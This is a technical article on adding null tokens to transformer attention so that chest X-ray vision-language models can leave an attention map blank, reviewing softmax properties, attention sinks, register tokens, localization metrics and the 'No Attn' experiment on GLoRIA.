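# Null tokens in transformer attention as a way for a model to decline to produce an explanation map

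## Attention maps and why they cannot be blank

Many models that handle images and text together compute, for a given word or sentence, a weight for each region of the image. Developers draw these weights over the image as a heatmap, called an attention map, which is bright where the weight is high, to show which regions the model connected with the text. In radiology, for example, a doctor who reads "small right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung) in a machine-drafted report will want to see where on the X-ray that came from.

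These maps are hard to trust because standard attention weights always add up to 1. Every image therefore receives the same total weight and gets a heatmap, even if nothing in it fits the text. One remedy is a null token, an extra learned slot that can take weight away from the image. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2022) tried this on chest X-rays in *That's the Wrong Lung!*, calling their variant the "No Attn" model.

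### From a query to a heatmap

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, gives the usual formulation of attention. It uses three kinds of vectors, or lists of numbers. Whatever needs information, such as a word, has a query. Every place that could supply the information, such as an image region, has a key, which is compared with the query, and a value, which holds the content to pass on.

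The model takes the dot product of the query with each key: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides by the square root of the key's length, d, which keeps the numbers from growing with the size of the vectors. The outcome is a match score, or logit, for each region. The softmax function then turns the logits into weights, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all queries at once, with the vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this is

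$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For a single query with logits z₁ to z_M over M regions, the weight of region j is

$$a_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+\dots+e^{z_M}}$$

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so no region's weight is exactly zero. The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights add up to 1 and at least one region must have a weight of 1/M or more.

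To make a heatmap, a program puts the weights back into the grid of regions they came from and enlarges that grid to the size of the image. It usually does this with bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a blend of the nearest grid values.

### What the softmax discards

Adding the same constant C to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by e^C, so the factor cancels and the weights don't change. An appendix to *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on tool use by AI agents, proves the converse, that two sets of logits give the same softmax output only if they differ by a constant. The softmax therefore preserves every difference between the regions' scores and loses only their common level, which would distinguish an image in which everything matches from one in which nothing does.

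An image with four regions makes this concrete.

| Logits of the four regions | Resulting weights |
|---|---|
| −5, −5, −5, −5 (all bad matches) | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 (all good matches) | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| −3, −5, −5, −5 (one slightly less bad) | 71%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 (one slightly better) | 71%, 10%, 10%, 10% |

The first two rows give the same flat map. The third is arguably worse for a user, because a region that matches badly, but slightly better than its neighbours, gets most of the weight and looks like a confident finding.

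Many models also divide the logits by a constant called the temperature. This changes the weights because, as *The Z-loss* (2016) notes, softmax is unchanged by shifting its inputs but not by scaling them. Doubling the temperature in the third row lowers the top weight from 71% to 48%. Changing the temperature cannot restore the lost level, however, because equal logits give equal weights at any temperature.

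*RadZero* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in CARZero, an earlier chest X-ray model, using an X-ray with an effusion on the right side. CARZero's attention map highlights the lower right lung when the text is "There is right effusion", and still does when the text is "There is left effusion". CARZero also computes a separate probability that the image and text match, which drops from 0.560 for the first text to 0.048 for the second. The model therefore contains information that the second text does not fit, but the heatmap does not show it.

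A softmax map over M patches can be flat, with a value of 1/M everywhere, although Park and colleagues write that softmax maps inevitably show high values somewhere. How bright a flat map looks depends on the colour scale. Their model, RadZero, instead maps the similarity between the text and each image patch on a fixed scale, and the values don't have to sum to a fixed total. For a normal X-ray and the text "There is atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung), that map stays dark.

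### Chest X-rays, reports and contrastive training

The "No Attn" model and related models learn from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. McInerney and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of such pairs, together with Chest ImaGenome, which links report sentences to boxes around parts of the anatomy. Much of a report is negative or administrative. A typical sentence, "No effusion is present", does not correspond to any particular spot on the image.

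Their starting point was GLoRIA, a model that Huang, Shen and colleagues (2021) trained with a contrastive method. Such training needs two networks, an image encoder that turns an X-ray into vectors and a text encoder that does the same for a report. The only supervision is the pairing of reports with images, and nobody marks regions in the images.

Huang and colleagues had 191,229 image-report pairs and trained on 48 at a time. For each image in a batch, the program measures its similarity to all 48 reports and converts the similarities into shares with a softmax. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true report's share. An untrained model would give the true report a share of about 1/48, for a loss of about 3.9, while a perfect model's loss would approach zero. Training adjusts both encoders to lower the loss, which moves true pairs closer together and mismatched pairs apart. The program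 also computes a loss in the other direction, comparing each report with all 48 images.

This global loss compares whole images with whole reports. GLoRIA adds a local loss because a disease often occupies a small part of the X-ray. The image encoder divides the picture into a 19 by 19 grid of 361 regions, each with its own vector. For every word, the model computes the dot product of the word's vector with each region's vector and applies a softmax across the 361 results. It then sums the region vectors using those weights, which gives an image summary specific to that word. The similarities between words and their summaries combine into a second matching score for the image and the report, which a second contrastive loss uses. In the terms of Vaswani and colleagues, the word is the query and the region vector is both key and value. The survey *CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2023) points out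 that "attention" in GLoRIA simply means semantic similarity.

The weights are therefore trained indirectly. A weighting lowers the loss if it helps to pick the right report out of 48. The loss does not measure whether the weight for "effusion" falls on fluid, and words like "no" or "is" also receive 361 weights that sum to 1. Huang and colleagues grant that attention is not explanation, though they expect well-trained weights to pick out the regions that correspond to a word. McInerney and colleagues average the maps of a sentence's words to get one map for the sentence, which also sums to 1.

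McInerney and colleagues also measured how spread out the maps are, using entropy, which is zero when one region has all the weight and highest when the weight is even. For 361 regions the maximum is ln 361, or 5.889. The released GLoRIA model averages 5.828, about what an even spread over 340 regions would give, so a heatmap with a distinct bright patch can come from nearly flat weights. As a control, they trained a version on randomly chosen sentences, so that there was no real link between text and image to learn. Its entropy was 5.889, equal to the maximum to three decimals. This real model shows the same ambiguity as the four-region example, because a network that has learned no connection between text and image produces the same map as one for which every region fits equally well.

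### Three reasons to leave a map blank

There are at least three situations in which a user would be better off with no heatmap, and they call for different responses.

**The text refers to no region.** *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) gives the example "PA views provided", which describes how the X-ray was taken. Some real findings also belong in this category. In *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024), radiologists were asked to draw boxes for 7,037 positive findings, but 11.7% of these received none. Most often the finding was diffuse or global, such as osteopenia (low bone density), and the radiologists had been told to draw nothing if the boxes would cover more than half of the image.

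**The finding is absent.** Either the sentence is negative ("No pneumothorax"), or it describes a finding that the image does not contain, as with the left effusion in CARZero's example. PadChest-GR has 3,422 negative sentences, about a third of its total.

**The model is unsure where the finding is.** The text refers to a place and the finding is there, but the model does not score any one location clearly above the others.

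The first two situations are common. When Zhang and colleagues cleaned the sentence-to-box links in Chest ImaGenome, 64% of the sentence entries ended up with no box. This figure is approximate because it relies on the dataset's own normality labels, but even if it were much lower, a model that always draws a map would often draw one for sentences that have no matching region. They treat abstaining on text without a region and expressing confidence in a predicted region as separate abilities, and they list GLoRIA as having neither.

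McInerney and colleagues suggest that a large weight on their null token could mean that there is nothing abnormal to highlight, or that the model is not confident in its heatmap. The weight alone may not distinguish these cases, which are close to opposites for a doctor. A blank map is the correct output beside "no effusion", but beside "small effusion" it may be a reason to look at the X-ray again.

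### How to score a map

Localization is how well the highlighted pixels match the region an annotator marked. McInerney and colleagues upsample the attention weights to give every pixel a score, count the pixels inside the annotated boxes as positive, and compute three measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance level is 50%. Average precision is based on a ranking of the pixels from highest score to lowest. For each positive pixel, precision is the share of positives among the pixels up to and including it, and average precision is the mean of those shares. Its chance level is roughly the fraction of the image that the boxes cover, so large boxes raise it. Intersection over union (IOU) requires a cut-off for which pixels count as highlighted,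 such as the top 10%. It is the area that the highlighted pixels and the boxes share, divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose an image has six pixels, three of them inside the box, and the map ranks them from highest to lowest as in, in, out, in, out, out. The inside pixel ranks higher in eight of the nine pairs of one inside and one outside pixel, so AUROC is 89%. At each inside pixel, the share of pixels ranked so far that are in the box is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the mean of these shares gives an average precision of 92%. If we highlight the top three pixels, two are in the box, and the highlighted area and the box together cover four pixels, so IOU is 50%.

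IOU values need careful interpretation because even a perfect map can score low. If the boxes cover 40% of an image and the cut-off keeps only the top 5% of pixels, the IOU cannot exceed 0.125. Radiologists' boxes also overlap only partly. Where Coelho de Castro and colleagues had a second radiologist's boxes for a finding, the median IOU between those boxes and the official ones was 0.530.

AUROC can also show the effect of the softmax removing the common level of the logits. Within one image, the softmax preserves the order of the regions, so the logits and the weights should score almost the same. The difference appears when pixels from many images are ranked together. Park and colleagues did this for CARZero on X-rays with and without pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The attention weights reached an AUROC of 85.6% and the raw logits 92.8%, which suggests that the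 common level of the logits helps distinguish affected images from unaffected ones. Drawing the map from the logits is not a simple fix, however, because they did slightly worse than the weights at outlining the pneumothorax in affected images alone. Park and colleagues attribute this to the inconsistent scale of dot products across image-text pairs.

A model gets no credit for a correct blank map under AUROC, average precision or IOU at a fixed percentage of pixels, because all three stay the same when every pixel's score in an image is multiplied by 0.01. The annotations add to the problem. Chest ImaGenome originally linked "There is no pleural effusion, pneumothorax, or pulmonary edema" to six boxes, including both lungs. McInerney and colleagues note that such sentences may be easy to score well on, because the lungs fill most of the picture whatever the text. Zhang and colleagues removed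 the boxes for this sentence when they cleaned the data, so it has no positive pixels and AUROC cannot be computed. For these cases they use negative accuracy, which tests whether a model correctly returns no region.

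## How an added token takes attention away from the image

A null token is an extra vector to which the softmax can assign weight. McInerney and colleagues place a learned vector alongside the 361 region vectors of an X-ray, just before the attention step. The model takes the dot product of each word's vector with this extra vector, as it does for every region, so the softmax runs over 362 logits instead of 361. The weights still sum to 1, but the null token's share, called the null score, is not assigned to any part of the image.

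### The null score and the number of regions

Let s₀ be the null token's logit and s₁ to s_M the logits of the M regions. The null score a₀ is

$$a_0=\frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_M}}$$

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by the numerator turns this into

$$a_0=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_0-L)}}=\sigma(s_0-L),\quad\text{where}\quad L=\ln\left(e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_M}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero. L is the log-sum-exp of the region logits, a softened maximum that is at least the largest region logit and exceeds it by at most ln M. The null score therefore depends only on the difference between the null logit and L, a pooled score for the whole image.

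Including the null token in the softmax makes the weights depend on the common level of the logits, which an ordinary softmax discards. For the four-region images from the previous section, with the null logit set to 0, the null score is 97% if all four regions have logits of −5 and below 0.01% if all four have logits of 8. For the image with logits of −3, −5, −5 and −5, the null token gets 93% of the weight and the region with the highest logit gets 5%, down from 71% under the plain softmax.

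The null score measures this level only relative to s₀. Adding the same constant to every logit, including the null token's, still changes nothing, as *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on protecting language models from malicious instructions, notes for a similar design. In the "No Attn" model, s₀ is the dot product of a word's vector and the null vector, which is the same for every X-ray, so s₀ varies with the text but not with the image. If one sentence gets different null scores on two X-rays, the difference therefore comes entirely from the region logits, whereas the null scores of two sentences on the same X-ray may differ because of the wording alone.

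The null token's share of the attention also depends on the number of regions. If all 361 regions have the same logit, L is higher than that logit by ln 361, or 5.89. A null token that matches the word as well as each region does gets 1/362 of the weight, and it reaches 50% only when its logit is 5.89 higher than theirs. The table compares this grid with one twice as fine in each direction, with four times as many regions.

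| Null logit minus region logit | Null score with 361 regions | Null score with 1,444 regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 5% | 1% |
| 5.89 | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 89% | 67% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |

The match between text and image is the same in both columns. At the finer resolution, the null logit would have to rise by ln 4, or 1.39, to bring the null token's share of attention back to 50%. Training on the finer grid might well produce that increase, but nothing guarantees it, so a cut-off chosen for one grid should not be carried over to another.

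Pooling also hides how the match is spread over the image. If the null score is 50% with 361 equal regions, raising the logit of one region by 8 lowers the score to about 10%, and so does raising all 361 region logits by 2.2. A strong match in one place and a slight match everywhere can therefore give the same null score, although only the first gives a map with a clear bright spot.

Some designs also limit the null score. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1, lies between −1 and 1. If a model divides cosine similarities by a temperature τ, the null logit can exceed the region logits by at most 2/τ. With 361 regions, the null score can then reach 50% only if τ is 0.34 or less. McInerney and colleagues' formula uses plain dot products, which have no such limit.

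### What the null token does to the map

Let p_j be the weight that region j would have without the null token. Adding the token leaves each region's numerator alone and enlarges the denominator that all of them share, so the new weight is

$$a_j=(1-a_0)\,p_j$$

For a single word, the null token reduces every weight in the map by the same factor, so the pattern stays the same. Miller (2023) makes the same point about ratios between weights in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post that proposes a similar change for language models. Adding a null token to an already trained model would therefore not change AUROC, average precision or IOU at a fixed percentage for single-word maps. A highlight can move only if training with the null token changes the word and region vectors.

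Sentence maps behave differently. A sentence map is the average of N word maps, so the weight of region j in it is

$$\bar a_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-a_{i0})\,p_{ij}$$

where a_{i0} is the null score of word i. Each word counts in proportion to the weight it leaves on the image.

Suppose a sentence has two words and the image has two regions, the base of the right lung and a corner. "Effusion" puts 60% of its image weight on the lung and 40% on the corner, while "is" puts 10% on the lung and 90% on the corner. Without a null token, the average is 35% for the lung and 65% for the corner, so the corner is brighter. With a null score of 10% for "effusion" and 90% for "is", the average is 27.5% for the lung, 22.5% for the corner and 50% for the null token. The lung is now brighter, although each word still divides its image weight between the two regions in the same ratio.

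This weighting usefully plays down words such as "is" or "there", but it also makes the average null score of a sentence hard to interpret. Take a sentence of twenty words in which one word has a null score of 0 and the other nineteen have 99%. The average is 94%, but 84% of the weight that remains on the image comes from the one word with a null score of 0, so the faint map could accurately show the finding despite the high average. A sentence in which all twenty words have a null score of 94% has the same average, so the separate word scores are needed to tell the two sentences apart.

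### Why the score can get stuck

Training adjusts the null logit according to how much a small change in it would alter the output. The slope of the logistic function determines this:

$$\frac{\partial a_0}{\partial s_0}=a_0(1-a_0)$$

The slope of the null score with respect to the null token's logit is greatest at a score of 50%, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.0099 at 99% and about 0.001 at 99.9%. It also shrinks as the score nears zero. With 361 image regions and equal logits, a new null token starts with a score of 1/362, where the slope is about 1% of its maximum.

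A null score near 1 also slows learning for the regions. The derivative of a region's weight with respect to its own logit is a_j(1 − a_j), which cannot exceed 1 − a₀. Once the null token has 99.9% of the weight for a word and image, the model learns very little from that pair about which region the word belongs to, even if the null token should not have that weight.

The small gradients at null scores near 0 or 1 are a more serious problem when nearly every example has such a score, because few examples are then left to correct the null vector. All words and images share that vector, so examples with moderate scores continue to move it. Huang and colleagues also trained GLoRIA with Adam, an optimizer that enlarges the steps for parameters whose gradients are consistently small. The gradient never reaches exactly zero, which is one of Miller's reasons for preferring an extra term in the softmax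 to "clipped softmax", which sets small weights to zero and has no gradient there.

### What the extra slot returns

The design must specify both the null score and what the null token adds to the output when it receives attention weight, which depends on whether the token has a value vector.

Miller's version has no value and nothing to learn. It adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$\text{softmax}_1(s)_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_M}}$$

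Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is the same as adding a slot with a logit of 0 and a value of zero, because e⁰ = 1. When every region logit becomes very negative, all the region weights approach 0, which cannot happen with ordinary softmax. Miller presented the idea as an opinion and invited others to run the experiments.

OpenAI later used a similar method in its open language models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every attention head (one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer) has a learned number in the denominator, which lets the head attend to no token. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) writes the added term as e^s, with s learned, in place of Miller's fixed 1. That difference would be important for an image with 361 regions. With a fixed null logit of 0, the region logits would have to be around −5.89 for a null score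 of 50%, while a learned null logit can adjust to the region logits.

| Design | What training adjusts | What the slot returns |
|---|---|---|
| Null vector among the image regions ("No Attn" model) | One vector, used as both key and value | That vector, the same for every image |
| Off-by-one softmax | Nothing | Nothing |
| Learned logit (gpt-oss) | One number per attention head | Nothing |
| Learned logit with a learned value | A number and a value vector | That value vector, the same for every input |
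| Register tokens | Vectors that enter the network with the image patches | Content that the layers compute from the image |

A visual sentinel, the null slot in some image-captioning models, differs from all of these because the model recomputes its content for each word.

A null slot that returns a zero vector makes sense inside a transformer. Each layer adds its attention output to the token's existing vector, so a smaller output changes the token less. The same slot would not work in GLoRIA, where the local loss compares a word with its image summary by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Weight on the slot would shorten the summary without changing its direction, so the loss would stay the same and training could not adjust the null score. The "No Attn" vector avoids this problem because it is nonzero, so weight on it changes the summary's direction and therefore the loss.

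### How the token gets its role without a label

No training example is labeled as having nothing to highlight, so the null vector's role has to come from the contrastive loss.

The image summary for the word "is" varies from one X-ray to the next, but the variation hardly helps to identify the X-ray that belongs with the text, so it adds noise to the matching score. Moving the word's weight to the null vector removes this noise by making the summary nearly the same for every image in the batch. The summary for "effusion", however, can separate an X-ray with fluid from one without, so moving that word's weight to the null vector would discard useful information and raise the loss. Training should therefore raise the null score for words whose image summaries are unhelpful and lower it for the others.

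This argument follows from the form of the loss, and McInerney and colleagues did not test it separately. It implies that the loss can reward attention to a region that helps to find the right pair, even if a doctor would not want to see that region highlighted. For example, "No effusion is present" fits some X-rays and not others, and the model has to attend to the lower lungs to determine which. The loss therefore does not encourage a high null score for this sentence, although a blank map may be the best thing to show. A real but very common finding, on the other hand, could get a high null score because it does little to single out one image.

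The null vector is also not entirely neutral, because a word whose vector lies close to it gets a well-matching summary from any image, which raises the text's score against every X-ray. The half of the loss that compares one image with many texts penalizes this when the text is the wrong one, which somewhat discourages the model from using the null token as an easy match.

### What happens without a null token

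Training often turns an ordinary token into a substitute for an added one. Such a token is called an attention sink, meaning that it draws a lot of attention but carries little relevant content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token of the text gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads. A common explanation, according to the survey, is that softmax weights must add up to a fixed total.

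*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compared language models with different learned additions to their attention layers. A learned key moved the attention sink away from the first token, with or without a learned value, and performance remained comparable. A learned value without a key did not move it. Surplus attention therefore needs a reliable key, but the value paired with that key can be empty.

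The value may still matter for other reasons. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) studies huge activations, a few numbers inside these networks that are vastly larger than the rest. It compares three trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, that performed equally well. The huge activations disappeared in the version with a learned key and value in its attention layers, but remained in the standard model and in the version with a learned token at the start of the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss still relies on huge activations at its first token because its learned logit has no value attached. If that hypothesis is right, a model with a null slot can still have an accidental sink, and the null score would miss the surplus attention that goes to that sink.

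Researchers also disagree about the purpose of sinks. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, describe two existing accounts: sinks make up for a missing bias term, or they switch off a head that has nothing to contribute. They propose a third account for sinks that appear later in the text, which is that these sinks mark a group of tokens so that deeper layers can find them again. On this account, attention on a sink is part of the computation and does not mean that nothing matched. The cause may also vary by model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that setting one learned query bias to zero drastically shrank the sink in that model.

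### Background patches and registers

Images have no first word to absorb surplus attention, so it goes elsewhere. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token, a vector that passes through many attention layers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) described bright specks in the attention maps of such models, mostly on plain background. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels, the specks coincided with tokens that had unusually large norms, or vector lengths. Most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150.

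Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these tokens to find out what they contained. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were more informative about the image as a whole. On a set of aircraft photographs, classifiers identified the aircraft type 79.1% of the time from a single high-norm token and 17.1% of the time from a single ordinary one. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model recycles patches that resemble their neighbours, discarding the local detail and using the space for information about the whole image.

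"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposed adding register tokens, learned vectors that join the patches at the input, pass through every layer and are discarded after the last one. Models trained with registers no longer had high-norm patches, and in DINOv2 a single register was enough to remove the visible specks from the attention maps. The effect on later tasks varied. On one test of finding objects without labels, DINOv2's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4, while that of OpenCLIP, which learns from images with captions, fell slightly from 38.8 to 37.1.

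A register takes attention away from the image patches much as a null token would, but it would be a mistake to read its weight as a null score. The "No Attn" vector is added after the image encoder and contains no information about the particular X-ray. A register exchanges information with the patches at every layer and ends up with a summary of the image, so a high weight on it may well mean that the model is using the image. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that in DINOv2 the registers carry more coherent information about high-level concepts, while high-norm patches relate more to structure and texture.

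Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed several of the original findings but also saw high-norm tokens in some small models. The first study had treated having a high norm and dominating the attention map as the same thing, but they found that in DINOv2-L, the second-largest size they compared, a patch can dominate the map without having a high norm. Checking the norms is therefore not enough to detect spurious highlights, and a developer has to look at the attention itself.

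Adding registers normally requires retraining the model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. They traced the high norms in one OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons that were consistently very active on the outlier patches. They then appended a token filled with zeros, copied each neuron's highest activation to it and set that neuron to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the new token, the attention maps became cleaner, and accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs without further training stayed at 71.3%. That accuracy dropped by about 20% when they set the neurons to zero everywhere without adding a token, so the model needed the activations, but not on the image patches.

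### The same problem in chest X-rays

Medical images contain a lot of redundant background. In *Seeing the Trees for the Forest*, Huy, Huynh and colleagues (2025) found that CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports, had high norms on patches outside the diseased areas. When they used the model to locate a disease, the location it gave overlapped more with the map of norms than with the region annotators marked. The text was also more similar to healthy patches than to diseased ones. Huy and colleagues attribute this partly to training that compares only whole images with whole texts, the weakness that GLoRIA's local loss is meant to address.

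Disease-aware prompting addresses this problem without adding a token. It uses an existing explanation method to make a rough map of the patches that matter for the disease text, then multiplies the patch vectors inside the network by this map. This strengthens the likely disease patches and weakens the background. Training on the reweighted images brings the text closer to the strengthened patches and moves it away from the others, while a decoder learns to draw the disease region. After training, the model needs only the original image and the text.

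Huy and colleagues report a 20.74% improvement in localization over earlier methods across three chest X-ray datasets. That figure is for the whole method, including the new losses and the decoder, so it does not measure the harm from background norms alone. The method also assumes that the text describes something visible. If the disease is absent, the rough map still marks some patches as the most relevant, and the method strengthens those. It can improve the position of a highlight, but it does not let the model leave the map blank.

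GLoRIA and related models seem to behave similarly. McInerney and colleagues noticed while reviewing heatmaps that many of the models, when wrong, highlighted the edges or corners of the X-ray, though they did not measure how often this happened. They suspect that these models default to a region that looks alike in most images, and they see the null token as an alternative to that region. The mechanism may differ from CheXzero's, because GLoRIA's image encoder is a convolutional network and has no attention layers in which patches could become sinks.

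### Adding a slot to a model that already has sinks

McInerney and colleagues trained their model with the null token from the start. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) tried the harder case of adding slots to a model already trained without them. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes their entry for a competition in which a simulated robot does chores such as making popcorn. Their model receives images from three cameras, with each image divided into 256 cells, and produces the robot's movements.

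To understand failures, the team overlaid the attention from the movement tokens on the camera images at every step. The maps were almost useless because the same few cells lit up in all three cameras and in every frame, whatever the robot was doing. The average maps of different episodes had a correlation of 0.97. The 12 hottest cells received 31.9% of all attention on the images but made up less than 5% of the grid. One cell received up to 29% of the attention on the right wrist camera.

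Larchenko and colleagues traced this to the pretrained image encoder's position embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each cell's position. The worst cell's embedding had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22. These vectors are the same for every image, so the cells drew attention regardless of their content.

The team added alternatives at four levels: eight registers per camera inside the image encoder, eight spare tokens in the part of the model that combines images with the task, four spare tokens in the part that generates movements, and a null slot in every attention layer of those last two parts. Each null slot has a learned logit and, unlike the one in gpt-oss, a learned value.

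Early in the main training run, the hot cells were unchanged and the new registers had barely changed. The small slope at low weights could explain this, since a new token that receives little attention also gets little gradient, but the team did not investigate. To make the registers take over from the hot cells, the team copied the hottest cells' position embeddings into the registers, replaced each of those cells' embeddings with the average of its neighbours, and reset the optimizer's running statistics for the edited parameters. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps.

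After these changes, the attention maps followed the objects and the robot's grippers. The published before-and-after pictures come from different tasks and use different colour scales, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison on the same frames would be. The team also ran no ablation, which would have compared otherwise identical models trained with and without each addition. Because the loss recovered, they think the changes did no harm, but they say that they have no evidence of a higher success rate and that they chose the numbers of registers and other slots fairly arbitrarily. They added several kinds of slot and also edited the old embeddings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in the maps came from the new slots and how much from repairing the faulty cells.

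## The chest X-ray experiment with a null token

In December 2022, McInerney and colleagues published the first known test of a null token as a way for a chest X-ray model to decline to highlight anything. They began with a fault in GLoRIA, whose maps often looked reasonable but hardly changed with the text.

### How little GLoRIA's maps depended on the text

They first scored the released GLoRIA model on the 1,000 image-report pairs in Chest ImaGenome that people had checked by hand. The AUROC was 69.07%, well above chance. But a map that highlighted the lungs regardless of the text could also score well, so this result does not show that the maps follow the sentences.

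To find out how much the text mattered, McInerney and colleagues made four kinds of changes and scored the maps again:

- They swapped "left" and "right", so that "Small right pleural effusion is stable" became "Small left pleural effusion is stable".
- They shuffled the boxes among the sentences of a report.
- They replaced the sentence with a random one from elsewhere in the dataset.
- They replaced the boxes with those of a different image.

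A map that follows the text should score much worse after any of the first three changes. After a left-right swap, for example, the highlight should move to the other lung, and the AUROC against the original boxes should fall below 50%. The team scored each change on the examples where it should matter most. They used sentences whose boxes include only one lung for the swap, and the 10% of instances whose reports had the least overlap between the boxes of different sentences for the shuffle.

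GLoRIA's score fell noticeably only with boxes from other images. Its maps therefore fit the anatomy of the particular X-ray, but when the text named the left lung instead of the right, they still fit the boxes for the right lung almost as well.

A radiologist also rated the maps from 1 to 5. GLoRIA averaged 3.1 for recall (how much of the relevant region the map covers), 1.8 for precision (how much of the highlighted area is relevant) and 1.7 for intuitiveness. A recall of 3 means the map covers 40–60% of the region, and a precision of 2 means 20–40% of the highlighted area is relevant. An intuitiveness of 1 means the map is unhelpful or misleading, and 2 means it has very little in common with an intuitive map.

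### The models they compared

GLoRIA was trained on CheXpert, a different chest X-ray dataset, and McInerney and colleagues thought the change of dataset might explain some of the poor ratings. They retrained it on MIMIC-CXR, and this retrained model is the baseline for judging the null token.

The "No Attn" model differs from the baseline only in its null vector. Two other variants hide part of the text during training to stop the model from relying on a few telltale words. One hides each word with a probability of 30%, and the other hides clinical terms with a probability of 50%. Another variant is trained only on sentences that describe an abnormality. The team fine-tuned the "30-shot" model on 30 examples with boxes, rewarding attention inside the boxes, and used another 30 to decide when to stop training. The control is the model trained on random sentences.

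| Model | AUROC | Average precision | Picks the right sentence (local / global) | Divergence between maps for true and random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released GLoRIA | 69.07 | 51.68 | 55.2 / 70.3 | 0.08 |
| Retrained baseline | 55.84 | 41.22 | 70.2 / 82.9 | 0.04 |
| Word masking | 61.44 | 44.69 | 78.9 / 81.6 | 0.05 |
| Clinical masking | 54.67 | 40.61 | 68.5 / 81.5 | 0.03 |
| "No Attn" | 57.00 | 41.80 | 67.3 / 81.9 | 0.04 |
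| Abnormal sentences only | 55.89 | 43.42 | 72.1 / 76.6 | 0.11 |
| 30-shot | 63.90 | 52.80 | 67.2 / 79.6 | 0.17 |
| Random sentences (control) | 38.88 | 30.55 | 51.4 / 51.3 | 0.00 |

All columns except the last are percentages. The team also trained UNITER, a model with a different architecture, but gave it the true anatomical boxes as input, so its much higher localization scores are not comparable.

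McInerney and colleagues released their trained models and their code, which is forked from GLoRIA. Their paper does not give the null vector's starting values or scale, which could both affect the result. A vector of zeros would start with a logit of 0 for every word, while a large random vector would start with a high logit for some words and a low one for others. As the previous section explained, a null token that starts with a very small share of the attention learns slowly.

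It is also unclear whether the logits are normalized. Huang and colleagues describe a step in GLoRIA that normalizes the similarities for each region before the softmax, but the formula in McInerney and colleagues omits it. If the latter's code keeps this step and it confines the similarities to a fixed range, the null score has an upper limit, as it would with cosine similarity.

### Where the highlights fall

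With the null token, AUROC rose from 55.84% to 57.00% and average precision from 41.22% to 41.80%. These gains are small and could be due to chance differences between training runs, since McInerney and colleagues report only one value per model, without repeated runs or error margins.

The results were more encouraging for sentences about one lung, where AUROC rose from 53.45% to 56.47% and average precision rose from 28.87% to 32.65%. Most of the improvement was in the brightest part of the map. Among the brightest 5% of pixels, the share inside the boxes rose from 25.63% to 35.38%, while among the brightest 30% it barely changed, from 27.86% to 28.34%. Users mostly notice the brightest pixels, so the overall AUROC may understate the benefit.

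It is unclear how the null token produced these gains. It could reduce the influence of words such as "is" on the sentence map, or training with it could change the word and region vectors themselves. Rescaling each word's map to sum to 1 before averaging would remove the first effect and show how much of the gain remains, but the team did not report this test.

The annotated boxes are also often too large. If a sentence mentions a specific part of the lung, the annotation may also include a box around the whole lung. Removing whole-lung boxes wherever a smaller box on the same side was available increased the "No Attn" model's lead over the baseline to about 2.5 points on both measures (57.10% against 54.56% for AUROC, and 28.43% against 26.00% for average precision).

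The IOU figures call for more caution because they seem inconsistent with the reported precision. For the "No Attn" model, precision among the top 30% of pixels is 40.19%, so correctly highlighted pixels make up about 12% of the image on average. The highlight and the boxes together cannot cover more than the whole image, so the average IOU at this cut-off should be at least 12%. The published value is 4.32%, and the retrained baseline has the same discrepancy. At the 10% cut-off, the two measures are compatible only if the highlight and the boxes together fill nearly the whole X-ray. Either the two measures use different cut-offs or one of them contains an error.

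### A weak baseline

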